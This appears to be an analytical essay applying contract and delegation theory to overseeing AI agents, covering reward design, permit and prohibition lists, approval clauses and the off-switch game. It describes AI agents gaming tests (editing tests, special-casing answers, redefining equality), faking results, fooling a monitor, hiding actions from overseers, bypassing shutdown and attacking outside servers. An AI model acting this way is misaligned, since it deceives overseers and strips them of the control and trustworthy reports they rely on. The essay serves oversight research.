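In Carroll's model, the AI takes one action and can't try another after seeing the result. An AI agent repairing software can often try one fix, see whether it worked and then try another. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) adapts the model to this case. The agent has several projects, each with its own cost and an uncertain prize. He can investigate them one at a time, stop whenever he likes and hand over the best prize found so far. The principal knows only one of the projects.

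The best rules in this setting resemble debt. In the simplest version, the principal keeps everything up to a set level and the agent keeps the rest. The principal sets this level so that the agent just breaks even on the known project. For the honest repair, the level is 75. The repair works with probability 0.8 and then pays the AI 25, so the AI's expected payment is 20, equal to its cost. The principal's guarantee is 60, the expected value of the honest repair minus its cost.

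For a machine that either works or doesn't, this is the same payment rule as the quarter share, which guaranteed nothing in Carroll's model. But the AI can now continue after a failure. If it tries the free patch first and the patch fails, it can still make an honest repair, and on average it neither gains nor loses by doing so. Assuming it breaks this tie in the overseer's favour, she gets 61.5.

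The debt rule and the quarter share lead the AI to act differently when a partial repair is possible. Suppose the AI finds a free partial repair that is certain to be worth 10. A quarter share pays it 2.5, which is more than it expects to gain by continuing, so it stops and the overseer gets 7.5. The debt rule pays it nothing for a value this low, so it goes on to the honest repair. Durandard and colleagues explain that a principal whose agent searches should worry most about safe projects of low value, because they make the agent stop too early. Risky projects are less of a concern, since the agent can keep looking if they fail.

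Several rules give the overseer the same guarantee. Each must pay the AI exactly its cost on average if the known project is its only option, and must pay nothing until the overseer has kept at least that project's full net value. The overseer would therefore pay nothing for a repair worth less than 60. If the AI can repeat a failed repair, the guarantee rises to 75, because the AI keeps trying until it succeeds and the overseer then pays it 25. If the overseer knows of several projects at the start, she can no longer count on getting the full value in general, but she should still set a minimum below which she pays nothing.

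The overseer therefore needs to know whether the AI can continue after a failed attempt. A bad patch to a live system may destroy the data that an honest repair would need. The AI has then effectively taken a single action, and the guarantee of 60 no longer holds.

### What she must know about the listed action

All these guarantees depend on the AI really having the listed action at the stated cost. They differ in how much they suffer from a small error. If an honest repair costs the AI 21 instead of 20, the debt rule and the quarter share both pay too little for it, and the AI may do nothing. The half share still pays enough, and its guarantee falls only from 20 to 19. Dütting and colleagues describe this as a general property of fixed shares. Paying slightly too much costs the principal only slightly, while paying slightly too little can lose her the action altogether. (This also makes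 a good share easier to learn from the agent's responses.)

A larger error can remove the protection completely. If an honest repair is impossible, as intended solutions seem to have been for many ExploitGym tasks, the AI has no valuable alternative to give up, so the half share guarantees nothing.

The overseer and the AI also have to agree on how likely each action is to succeed. Carroll points out that his model combines complete uncertainty about which actions exist with agreement about the risks of each one. Suppose the AI underestimates the honest repair, believing it works only half the time. At a half share, it expects to earn 5 from the repair, so it would prefer a free action that produces slightly more than 10 on average. The overseer would then get about 5 instead of the 20 she thought was guaranteed.

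### When the reward costs the overseer nothing

Dütting and colleagues suggest paying AI agents by performance, for example by giving a marketing agent a share of the profit instead of a fee for each token it produces. If a client pays an AI supplier this way, Carroll's model applies directly, because the payment reduces what the client keeps. A supplier with enough money could instead pay the client 60 in advance and keep the whole output, which would guarantee the client the full net value of the honest repair. Carroll excludes this by not allowing negative payments.

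A training reward is different because it is a number in a computer program, and the overseer pays nothing when she raises it. She keeps the whole output, and α is the weight that the reward gives to output relative to the AI's costs. The AI takes an unlisted action only if α times its expected output is at least αE[*y*] − *c*. Whatever it does must therefore produce at least

E[*y*] − *c*/α

on average. For the repair example, this is 40 at a weight of one half, 60 at a weight of 1 and 78 at a weight of 10. As α increases, the minimum approaches the 80 that an honest repair produces. A large enough weight therefore nearly removes the problem of an AI choosing a worse action because it is cheaper.

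This works only if the AI's costs are not also the overseer's costs. If the 20 is computing time that she pays for, a large weight makes the AI waste computing time. At a weight of 2, the AI would slightly prefer a perfect repair that used 59 worth of computing time to the honest repair, and the overseer would be left with 41 instead of 60. If the AI's costs match hers exactly, a weight of 1 is best. It guarantees her the full 60, because the AI then maximizes output minus cost just as she would.

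### When the AI can fake the result

In Carroll's model, the principal sees the true output. An overseer of an AI more often sees a test result, a log or a rating, which the AI may be able to change. Suppose the AI has an unlisted free action that makes a worthless repair look successful every time. At a half share (α = 1/2), it earns 50 from faking and 20 from an honest repair, so it fakes. An overseer who pays real money loses 50 on a broken machine, although she had calculated a guaranteed payoff of 20. She had assumed she would keep (1 − α)/α for each unit she paid, which holds only if she receives the output she pays for.

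Changing the AI's share, α, doesn't help. Faking earns the AI 100α, and an honest repair earns it 80α − 20, which is less at every share. If faking has a cost, the AI prefers the honest repair only when that cost is above 20 + 20α. This threshold is 30 when α is 0.5, 60 when α is 2 and 220 when α is 10. The large values of α that nearly solved the effort problem therefore make faking worthwhile for the AI even at a much higher cost. If the reward is a training reward, the overseer doesn't pay the 50, but she still gets nothing instead of 80, and training reinforces the faking. OpenAI rewarded the agent in this way when it copied a software library it was supposed to recreate.

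Some of the extensions make the same requirement explicit. Kambhampati and colleagues let the result of the work have several dimensions, such as speed and quality, and the payment must then be proportional to the result's full value to the principal. Walton and Carroll likewise allow contracts over physical goods, with payments proportional to each good's value to the principal. In both extensions, the principal can see which result or good she received and knows its value. Neither covers an agent who can make one good look like another.

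An overseer can use imperfect measurements if she can limit how wrong they are. Suppose no action can make the measured output exceed the true output by more than *e* on average. The guarantee at a half share is then at least 20 − *e*, so an error of 5 leaves her with at least 15. For a training reward that isn't deducted from her output, the minimum output is 80 − 20/α − *e*. Increasing the weight α reduces 20/α but doesn't change *e*. She needs a value of *e* that holds for every action the AI can take, including the ones she hasn't thought of. An average error from past tests is not enough, because the AI will choose the action that exploits the largest error.

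She could also check some of the repairs by a method that the AI can't fake and give no reward for those that fail. At a weight of one half, faking is then worse for the AI than an honest repair if she checks more than 60% of the repairs. A larger weight lowers this threshold, because the AI's cost matters less compared with the reward it could lose. The threshold is 40% at a weight of 1 and approaches 20% at very large weights. A training reward can also be negative. With a penalty of 250 for each fake she catches, checking slightly more than 10% of the repairs is enough at a weight of one half.

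These figures assume that the check catches every fake, including those made in ways nobody has listed, and that the AI can't predict which repairs she will check. Otherwise, the AI could look for better disguises, as some of the ExploitGym agents did when they expected a scorer to read their transcripts.

### When the AI wants something besides the reward

So far, every action has had a cost of zero or more to the AI. But an unlisted action might give the AI something it values besides the reward. Carroll allows for this if the overseer knows the largest such benefit that any action could give. If that maximum is 10, the guarantee at a half share falls from 20 to 10, and the overseer does best by paying a share of about 0.61, which guarantees her about 12. If the maximum is 60 or more, no payment rule guarantees her anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where the agent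 could get very large private benefits, for example by stealing the entire output.

A training reward can be large enough to outweigh preferences of this kind. If an unlisted action could be worth up to 60 to the AI, a weight of 10 still guarantees an average output of at least 72. But the overseer needs some basis for the figure of 60. This limit is harder to check than the cost of an honest repair, because it must hold for the value the AI places on every action she hasn't thought of.

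The weight α also has to be part of the AI's actual objective. The overseer's rewards shape the AI's behaviour during training, but she usually stops giving them once she deploys it. The AI then acts on whatever aims training has left it with. If those aims differ from the reward, α describes how she trained the AI but not how it now chooses between actions, and the calculation gives no lower limit on its output.

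### When the measured output leaves out harm

In the repair example, the worst possible output is a machine that doesn't work, which is worth nothing, but an unlisted action could do much more damage. Suppose the AI finds a free method that repairs the machine with probability 0.9 but destroys customer records worth 500. If the overseer rewards only the repair, giving the AI half its value, the AI earns 45 on average and prefers this method to the honest one. She gets 90 of output on average, pays 45 and loses 500, for a payoff of −455. She takes this loss even though she measured the repair accurately, because the reward didn't account for the records.

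The overseer could subtract the damage from the output before calculating the reward. If she is paying real money, this helps less than one might expect, because she still can't make the payment negative. She has to pay the AI to avoid losses, even when it does nothing useful. In Carroll's version for outputs below zero, she pays a share of the amount by which the output exceeds the worst possible one. If the worst outcome is a loss of 45, the best share is 0.4 and her guaranteed payoff falls to 0. If it is a loss of 100, the best payoff she can guarantee is −20, and an overseer who judges by the worst case should not use the AI.

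A training reward doesn't have this problem, since it can be negative and costs her nothing. If she measures all the harm, the minimum of E[*y*] − *c*/α applies to output minus harm, however large the possible losses are. But she has to decide in advance which harms to measure, and an unlisted action may cause one she left out. In the ExploitGym tests, the benchmark was designed to record whether an agent had retrieved the flag, not what happened to other companies' servers, so giving that score more weight would not have made the attack on Hugging Face less attractive to the agents.

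## Listing what is permitted and listing what is forbidden

An overseer who can't build every harm into the reward can instead restrict what the AI may do. She can write a permit list of actions the AI may take, or a prohibition list of actions it may not take. If she knows every action, it makes no difference which list she uses. In the repair example, permitting only "do nothing" and "honest repair" has the same effect as forbidding the free patch.

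The choice between a permit list and a prohibition list matters when the overseer hasn't thought of the patch. A permit list then works like the default of "do nothing except the listed repair", which rules out both the patch and the better repair. A prohibition list allows both. The lists differ only in whether they allow actions she hasn't named, so she has to judge whether those actions are more likely to help or harm her. The choice also affects what the AI tells her.

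### What the AI has reason to reveal

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who delegates a decision to an agent. The agent knows of more actions than she does, and will also know more about the circumstances when the time comes to act. The model has three steps:

1. The agent reveals as many extra actions as he likes. The principal fully understands whatever he reveals.
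2. The principal decides which actions to permit. She can permit only actions she can name, and no money changes hands.
3. The agent learns the circumstances and picks one of the permitted actions.

Under a prohibition list, the agent has no reason to reveal an action the principal hasn't thought of, because he is already free to take it and telling her could only lead her to forbid it. Under a permit list, he can't take an action until she knows about it, so he has to reveal some. Auster and Pavoni show that he often gains by leaving out the actions near the limit she would set if she knew about every action.

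Suppose an AI has to repair a machine and can choose any method on a scale from 0, a light fix, to 1, a complete rebuild. The damage is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the AI will find out what it is. The AI's ideal method has the same number as the damage. The overseer's ideal is always 0.1 lower, a difference that economists call the agent's bias. For each of them, the loss is the square of the distance between the chosen method and their ideal.

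An overseer who knows all the methods lets the AI choose freely up to a cap. Below the cap, she loses 0.01 each time, which she accepts because she needs the AI's knowledge of the damage. When the damage is above the cap, the AI always uses the method at the cap, so the best cap equals her average ideal in those cases. If the cap is *c*, the damage in those cases averages (1 + *c*)/2, and her ideal averages 0.1 less. Solving (1 + *c*)/2 − 0.1 = *c* gives a cap of 0.8.

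Now suppose she knows only the methods up to 0.5. The AI reveals all the others except those between about 0.717 and 0.883. She would like to stop at 0.8, but the nearest methods she knows are 0.717 and 0.883, each about 0.083 away. If she stops at 0.717, the AI will do too little for badly damaged machines, and if she adds 0.883, it will sometimes do too much. Her expected loss is the same either way, and Auster and Pavoni assume that she then does what the agent prefers. (If she broke ties the other way, the AI could reveal a method slightly below 0.883, and she would strictly prefer to permit it.) So she permits 0.883, which she would have ruled out if she had known about 0.8.

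Hiding methods also harms the AI, which limits how wide a range it hides. When the damage is between 0.717 and 0.8, it has to use a method lighter than its ideal. For a gap that extends a distance *d* on each side of 0.8, the best *d* satisfies *d*²/2 = 0.02 − 0.2*d*. The left side is what the AI loses by widening the gap slightly, and the right side is what it gains from a higher top method when the damage is above 0.8. When *d* is close to zero, the left side is almost zero because a method very near the ideal is nearly as good as the ideal, so the AI always benefits from hiding at least a narrow range.

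| Overseer's knowledge and rule | What the AI may use | Overseer's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every method, either kind of list | 0 to 0.8 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| Knows 0 to 0.5, permit list, AI reveals selectively | 0 to 0.717, and 0.883 | 0.0095 | 0.0009 |
| Knows 0 to 0.5, prohibition list | Everything | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Knows 0 to 0.5, permit list, AI can't reveal anything | 0 to 0.5 | 0.0267 | 0.0417 |

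Hiding the middle methods cuts the AI's loss by about two thirds and raises the overseer's by about 10%. Nothing the AI does afterwards will surprise her, because she understood every method she permitted. Her losses match her predictions, so experience gives her no reason to suspect that a better method exists.

The permit list does only slightly better than the prohibition list here because the AI's ideal is never more than 0.1 from the overseer's, so even an unrestricted AI can't hurt her much. The difference would be far larger if one of the unlisted methods destroyed customer records worth 500. But the last row shows that, with objectives this close, an overseer who permits only what she already knows and gets no suggestions from the AI does worse than one who forbids nothing.

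### What the overseer needs to know about the limit

She can protect herself from selective disclosure by knowing one method close to the right cap. If she already knows about 0.82, the AI can't hide it, and the widest useful gap runs from 0.78 to 0.82. Her expected loss is then 0.00871, almost the same as with full knowledge. If she knows about 0.8, the AI does best by revealing everything. Knowing every method up to 0.7 doesn't help her, because the AI wouldn't have hidden any of those. An overseer with limited time to look for missing actions should therefore look near the point where she expects to set the cap. She should search a wider range if she and the AI disagree more, because the gap grows with the bias. With a bias of 0.2, the cap falls to 0.6 and the AI hides everything between about 0.434 and 0.766.

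Auster and Pavoni contrast this with a principal who can describe every action but doesn't know which ones are available. She would permit every action up to a cap, including any the agent hadn't mentioned, so the agent could no longer keep a gap in the permitted range by hiding the middle actions. The agent could at most try to influence where she sets the cap. The rule therefore depends on whether the principal has never thought of an action or doubts that it is possible.

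The overseer could also try to permit methods by description, such as "anything up to 0.8". In this example that would bring her loss back to 0.0087, because all the methods lie on a single scale that she can measure. Auster and Pavoni are more cautious about indirect descriptions in general, since whether they help or hurt depends on details the principal is unaware of. A method could measure 0.6 on the scale and still wipe the disk. (They also consider letting the agent request new actions after he learns the circumstances.)

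Some evidence suggests that people disclose in this way. In earlier work on financial advice, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors and found that less knowledgeable customers reported being offered fewer products and saw those products as more extreme. These are self-reports about human advisers, and an AI could copy the strategy only if it had a good idea of what the overseer didn't know. But the model also fits an agent who makes actions possible instead of revealing them, which is closer to an AI that writes its own tools and chooses which ones to submit for permission.

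### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security adopted the permit list long before AI agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for systems that control access to stored information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

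"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought, and that it is safer to refuse access to those objects than to grant it. A mistake in a permit list usually blocks a legitimate user, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a prohibition list usually lets in somebody who should have been kept out, which can go unnoticed in normal use. An overseer who expects to correct her list over time therefore learns more from a permit list.

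Auster and Pavoni's result limits this advantage. The AI tells the overseer about a missing permission when it wants that permission, but it doesn't tell her about the repair method numbered 0.8, because it is better off if she never thinks of it.

Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system has to check every access against the rules, including during start-up and recovery. A permit list cannot block a route that bypasses the check. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents found such a route to the internet.

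### Why patches favour the nearest action left

An overseer with a list of prohibited actions usually extends it after something goes wrong. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this tends not to work. If a new rule excludes the action an AI considers best, the AI moves to the action it ranks next. That action is often similar to the excluded one, since whatever made the original attractive probably applies to similar actions too. In one example, designers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to give them heroin. The AI is likely to find another drug, or some other method with much the same effect.

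In the repair example, this can go on for a long time. Under the quarter share, the AI uses a free patch that works with probability 0.1, and the overseer forbids it. Suppose the AI has another free patch that works with probability 0.09. That patch earns it 2.25, more than the zero it gets from an honest repair, so it switches, and the overseer's payoff falls from 7.5 to 6.75. If she forbids that one too, the AI moves to a patch that works even less often, and each prohibition leaves her slightly worse off until she has found them all.

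With a half share, the AI has an incentive to use only those free patches that work with probability above 0.4. The overseer still has to find and forbid those if she wants the full 40, but she can ignore the rest. The reward rule therefore determines how complete her prohibitions have to be.

According to Arbital, the problem arises only when the AI is searching for actions that serve some goal, the possible actions are too varied for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbours, and the AI doesn't fully understand what people value. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role, but few real tasks are small enough for such a check.

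*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers giving the AI enough examples of forbidden behaviour for it to work out the rest, but notes that the AI might infer restrictions other than those intended, or learn to manipulate the person giving the examples. A reader of the post objected that engineers know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches, and would never write one as narrow as a ban on breaking white vases. This is a fair point about failures that engineers understand, but it helps less with an unlisted action, because they see one instance of it and have to guess how far the category extends. Another reader, in a comment on the post, gave the real example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame. When rule changes blocked its strategy, Eurisko repeatedly found a similar one.

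### When a prohibition tells the AI something new

A prohibition can also reveal an action to an AI that hadn't thought of it. An AI instructed not to use the administrator password in a certain file learns that the password exists and where to find it.

Economists have studied the reverse case, in which the principal knows more than the agent. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) models a worker who doesn't realize that she can choose how much effort to make, and works at a habitual level. If the contract specifies an effort level, she becomes aware of the choice, and the employer then has to use performance pay to motivate her to choose well. This is expensive because she dislikes risk. The employer therefore leaves effort out of the contract unless her habitual level is much too low or much too high.

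If, however, some workers are already aware and the employer can't tell which, the aware ones take advantage of a contract meant for the others. Von Thadden and Zhao prove that the employer should stay silent while the share of aware workers is below some threshold, and inform everyone when it is above.

The repair example has a similar threshold. Suppose the overseer knows about the free patch but isn't sure whether the AI does, and suppose the AI ignores any unenforced prohibition.

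| What the overseer does | Her payoff if the AI hadn't thought of the patch | Her payoff if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a quarter share and says nothing | 60 | 7.5 |
| Forbids the patch by name but can't enforce this | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Forbids the patch by name and enforces this | 60 | 60 |
| Says nothing but pays slightly more than 2/7 | About 57 | About 57 |

Naming the patch does no harm if the overseer can enforce the ban. If she can't, she gives away 52.5 for nothing whenever the AI was unaware of the patch. Saying nothing and keeping the quarter share is better than giving the larger share only if the probability that the AI already knows is below about 5%. This probability rises as AI systems become more capable, so overseers should rely less on the AI's ignorance over time.

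Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, consider sophisticated agents who become suspicious when a contract seems to leave something out, and who may then refuse it or start investigating. Auster (2013), in *Asymmetric awareness and moral hazard*, identifies another reason for the principal to disclose a contingency. Once the agent is aware of it, the principal can write it into the contract and use it as evidence of what the agent did.

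### When one permitted tool contains everything else

A permit list protects the overseer only if she understands what each entry allows. "Read this file" is easy to understand, but the single entry "run code" covers everything a program can do on that machine. An overseer who adds it to her list is back to letting the AI do anything she hasn't forbidden, within the limits of the machine.

She may not be able to avoid this by permitting individual commands, because the same command can be honest work in one task and cheating in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compares eight coding models on twenty tasks and records patterns of behaviour that suggest cheating. In a task to repair a broken build system, every model showed one pattern, which involves searching the installed software. The paper treats this as ordinary engineering there, because nobody can repair a build system without looking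 at how it is set up. A list of permitted commands would have to allow the search for that task and perhaps forbid it for another.

Harmless steps can also combine into a harmful result. Saltzer and Schroeder note that people might work out an individual's data from a system that releases only group statistics. Suppose an AI may ask for the average salary of any group of at least nine employees. If ten employees average 50,000, and the nine other than Smith average 48,000, then Smith earns 68,000. The permit list allows both questions, so the overseer would also need a rule about combinations of questions.

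The overseer can replace a general tool with narrower ones. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a "protected subsystem", a set of programs and data that outsiders can use only through designated entry points. Instead of a command line, the AI might get a function that restarts one service. The overseer can check what that function does, but the AI loses every useful action she didn't build a function for.

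An overseer can instead keep the general tool and limit what it can reach. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes tests in which agents ran their code in disposable containers with no network access, one processor and 256 MB of memory. The overseer doesn't need a list of programs, because these limits apply to all of them. But the limits don't prevent misuse inside the container, where the agent writes the answer that the overseer will rely on.

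### Blocking access and offering a way out

Experiments on coding agents show how much each kind of restriction achieves. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes 103 algorithm problems and 349 repairs to real software projects from two established benchmarks and alters their automated tests to contradict the written instructions. One version of each task changes an expected answer, so that a test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. The other keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. A solution that follows the instructions cannot pass, so any pass counts as cheating.

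The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. They were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the software repairs with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the algorithm problems with one altered answer.

Many agents edited the tests, which broke an explicit prohibition. But Zhong and colleagues also found three methods that complied with the ban. Some agents wrote code that recognized the test and returned the answer it expected. Some redefined what "equal" means, so that any answer would pass the comparison. Others counted how many times a test had called the program and gave different answers on different calls. All three methods consist of writing code, which the agents were allowed to do. On the contradictory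 repairs, test editing made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

When the researchers made the tests read-only, the agents could no longer edit them but could still cheat in other ways. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing. Hiding the tests altogether reduced successful cheating to almost zero. It works even against methods nobody has listed, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it can't see. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks, because honest work uses the information in the tests too.

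The researchers also varied the instructions and gave agents a formal way to stop. An agent that found an error in a task could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. These are the rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of looser instructions, algorithm problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
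| Strictest instead of looser instructions, algorithm problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instead of looser instructions, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of looser instructions, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop, software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT-5, it worked far better on software repairs than stricter wording did, even though the strict instructions already told the model to stop. Some of the improvement may come from ending runs before the agent has failed repeatedly, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, since allowing several submissions raised cheating only from 33% to 38% on average across models. The option reduced performance on the original tasks relatively little.

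A reward model of the same situation suggests that a way out helps only if stopping is worth more to the AI than cheating and less than doing the job. Suppose an honest repair has become impossible, as the intended solutions apparently were for many ExploitGym tasks. Under a half share, the AI earns 5 from the free patch and 0 from doing nothing. If the overseer offers a reward of 10 for a truthful report that the repair is impossible, the AI reports it. When an honest repair is possible, the AI still earns 20 for making it, so it has no reason to give up early. Under a quarter share, no such reward works, because any reward large enough to beat the patch also beats the honest repair.

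Every set of instructions that Zhong and colleagues compared banned modifying tests, so their results can't show whether the ban gave any agent the idea. Later instructions add more methods to the ban. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which used the same kind of task with 20,111 agents, every agent received a rule against changing, deleting or bypassing tests, writing code for particular test inputs, or altering the evaluation software. The rule ended by telling agents to write ABORT if they couldn't complete the task, which was the only alternative it permitted.

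An overseer could also permit everything and use another model to look for cheating. In the 2025 study, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on algorithm problems but only 42–65% on software repairs. One agent got past a monitor by claiming that its change kept the software compatible with older versions.

These rates come from 2025 models on deliberately impossible tasks, so they don't show how often current systems cheat in ordinary work. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on twenty tasks that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating reported in earlier ones. That is too little evidence for such a broad claim. The comparisons between conditions in *ImpossibleBench* are more useful to an overseer than the rates, because they hold the model fixed and change the rule.

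### Restricting options as capability grows

Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, asks how much an overseer can achieve by removing an AI's opportunities to seize power or otherwise go rogue. His methods include limiting its tools, information and communication channels, and handing parts of its work to weaker, more trusted AIs. He thinks the main obstacle is that an advanced AI might use strategies that people couldn't have thought of beforehand or couldn't recognize while the AI was carrying them out. People can't remove the opportunity for a strategy in advance if they can't think of it, and watching the AI won't help if they can't recognize what it is doing.

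Actions the overseer never modelled affect prohibition lists most directly, since somebody has to think of an action to forbid it. A permit list avoids that requirement only while people understand everything the permitted actions can achieve, separately and together. Coding agents have already found uses for "write code" that the people instructing them didn't anticipate. For a much more capable AI, even a short list of simple permissions might allow combinations that no person would notice.

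Carlsmith thinks restrictions are most promising for systems that are useful but not superintelligent, whose strategies people can at least recognize. He argues that closing off some routes can make going rogue less attractive even to a superintelligence. But to close off every route reliably, people would need help from AI that is better than they are at finding such routes and that they can trust not to collude with the restricted AI. He is sceptical of any safety plan that depends on restricting a superintelligence's options without that help, and he expects that by then people will also need a mature science of controlling what AIs want.

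He recommends testing restrictions by having a capable team try to defeat them. An overseer can then discover that a permission allows more than she thought, without relying on the AI to tell her. But the team has to be about as capable as the AI and try its hardest, and even then the AI may find a route the team missed.

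## Approval requests and changes to the rule after a surprise

A permit list blocks every useful action the overseer hasn't thought of. She can recover some of them with an approval clause, which lets the AI ask to use an action that isn't on the list. In the repair example, suppose she pays a quarter share and permits only the honest repair. If the AI also has the better repair, which works with probability 0.9 and costs the AI 10, it asks to use that repair because it would earn 12.5. She agrees and gets 67.5. If the AI has the free patch instead, she refuses any request to use it and still gets 60.

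This works only if the AI expects the overseer to keep the quarter share after she learns about the better repair. She will be tempted to cut the share to one ninth, which just covers the AI's cost of 10 and leaves her with 80. An AI that expects the cut gains nothing by asking, so it may keep the better repair to itself. When the overseer can change the rule, the AI responds to the changes it expects as well as to the current rule.

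### Who decides what the rule leaves open

In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked who should have the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a case. They called this right residual control, and defined owning an asset as having that right over it. Ownership matters because people make efforts in advance that no contract can specify. An engineer who designs a tool for one factory's machine will put less effort into the design if the factory's owner can later refuse to let him use the machine until he lowers his price. If the engineer owns the machine, the factory's owner has the same reason to put in less effort herself. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary of the result, joint profit is highest when control goes to the party whose unspecifiable decisions affect that profit more.

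They apply this to AI by asking what it would mean to "sell the firm" to the system. Their example is an AI that tags photographs on a social network. As well as rewarding accurate tags, its designers could reward it for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. An offensive tag would hurt all three, so the AI would have a reason to avoid it even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But selling the firm in full would mean giving the AI the humans' true objective, which designers don't know how to write down.

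The overseer can keep residual control herself, but she then needs enough information to use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice. An approval clause gives the overseer formal authority over every new action, but she has real authority only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and much of what she knows about a proposal may come from the AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, more information can also hurt the principal. An agent who expects a well-informed principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so the principal can sometimes do better by staying uninformed, which makes her promise not to interfere credible.

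A third party can also fill the gaps. A human worker paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because courts, employers and neighbours would treat breaking it as a breach of an unwritten term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need to draw on these outside norms. They think building in a fixed set of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

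### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot would let a human make the final decision about its actions. The robot can act without oversight, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human. She knows how good its planned action would be for her, but the robot is unsure.

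Suppose an AI with this aim has found a new repair method. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the method is worth 40 to the overseer and a 30% chance that it does harm worth −50. Acting at once is worth 28 − 15 = 13 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI asks, the overseer allows the method only when it helps, so asking is worth 28. The advantage over the next best option is 15, which is the expected harm that her veto prevents. In general, if *U* is the action's value to her, the advantage of asking is

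min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)}.

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks both help and harm are possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision maker worse off.

The advantage shrinks if the overseer makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 28 − 43*e*, and the AI prefers to act without her when *e* is above about 35%. If the AI is 95% sure its method helps, it bypasses her when she is wrong more than about 6% of the time. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*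 (2025) proves that with a fallible human, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

The AI's uncertainty can also leave out a possible harm. If it believes the method is worth either 40 or 10 because it has never considered the customer records the method might destroy, it sees no harm for a veto to prevent. Asking and acting are then worth the same to it, so even a slight delay would be reason enough not to ask. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Carey, in which an agent with mistaken beliefs about the human's values or rationality can keep resisting correction. It also cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an AI with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by sometimes disobeying.

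The game covers uncertainty about what a known action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by using Harsanyi's method, with nature picking the action's value. The result holds even if the AI that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume finds an unlisted way around the switch, because their category of acting without oversight includes preventing a shutdown "by whatever means". A new way of doing so is worth 13, compared with 28 for asking.

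The result depends on the switch working when the AI waits. Suppose an earlier step of the AI's work started a copy of the program on another machine, and neither the AI nor the overseer realizes that the switch won't stop the copy. The AI asks, the overseer refuses, and the copy goes ahead anyway. Asking is then worth 13, although both think it is worth 28.

The result also depends on the AI's aim. An AI that wants its quarter share earns 2.5 from the free patch if it can bypass the overseer, and nothing if it asks and she refuses. It has no reason to value her veto, so her only protection is how hard the switch is to disable. If she has blocked every way of disabling it that she knows about, she expects 60, but one unlisted way reduces this to 7.5.

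*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to many steps. At each step, the AI can "play" (act alone) or "ask". The off-switch game is a special case. The AI asks because of rewards it has learned about, instead of built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. It learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when that is safe. An AI trained this way might still fail to ask about a new action if nothing in its training resembled the danger.

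### When the AI proposes a new action

Even if the AI can't get around the approval clause, it can choose what to propose and when. Auster and Pavoni study this in the second half of their paper on delegation. After the principal sets the permit list, the agent learns the circumstances and may propose one new action. The principal fully understands the proposal and either accepts it or keeps the original list.

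In the earlier example, repair methods lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's ideal method equals the damage, the overseer's ideal is 0.1 lower, and her best cap is 0.8. She knows only the methods up to 0.5. Without an approval clause, the AI hides only the methods between about 0.717 and 0.883.

With an approval clause, the AI reveals much less at the start. It can mention only the complete rebuild, numbered 1. She adds it to the list because 1 is closer to 0.8 than 0.5 is. Suppose the AI then inspects the machine and finds damage of 0.55. It proposes method 0.55, which she had never heard of.

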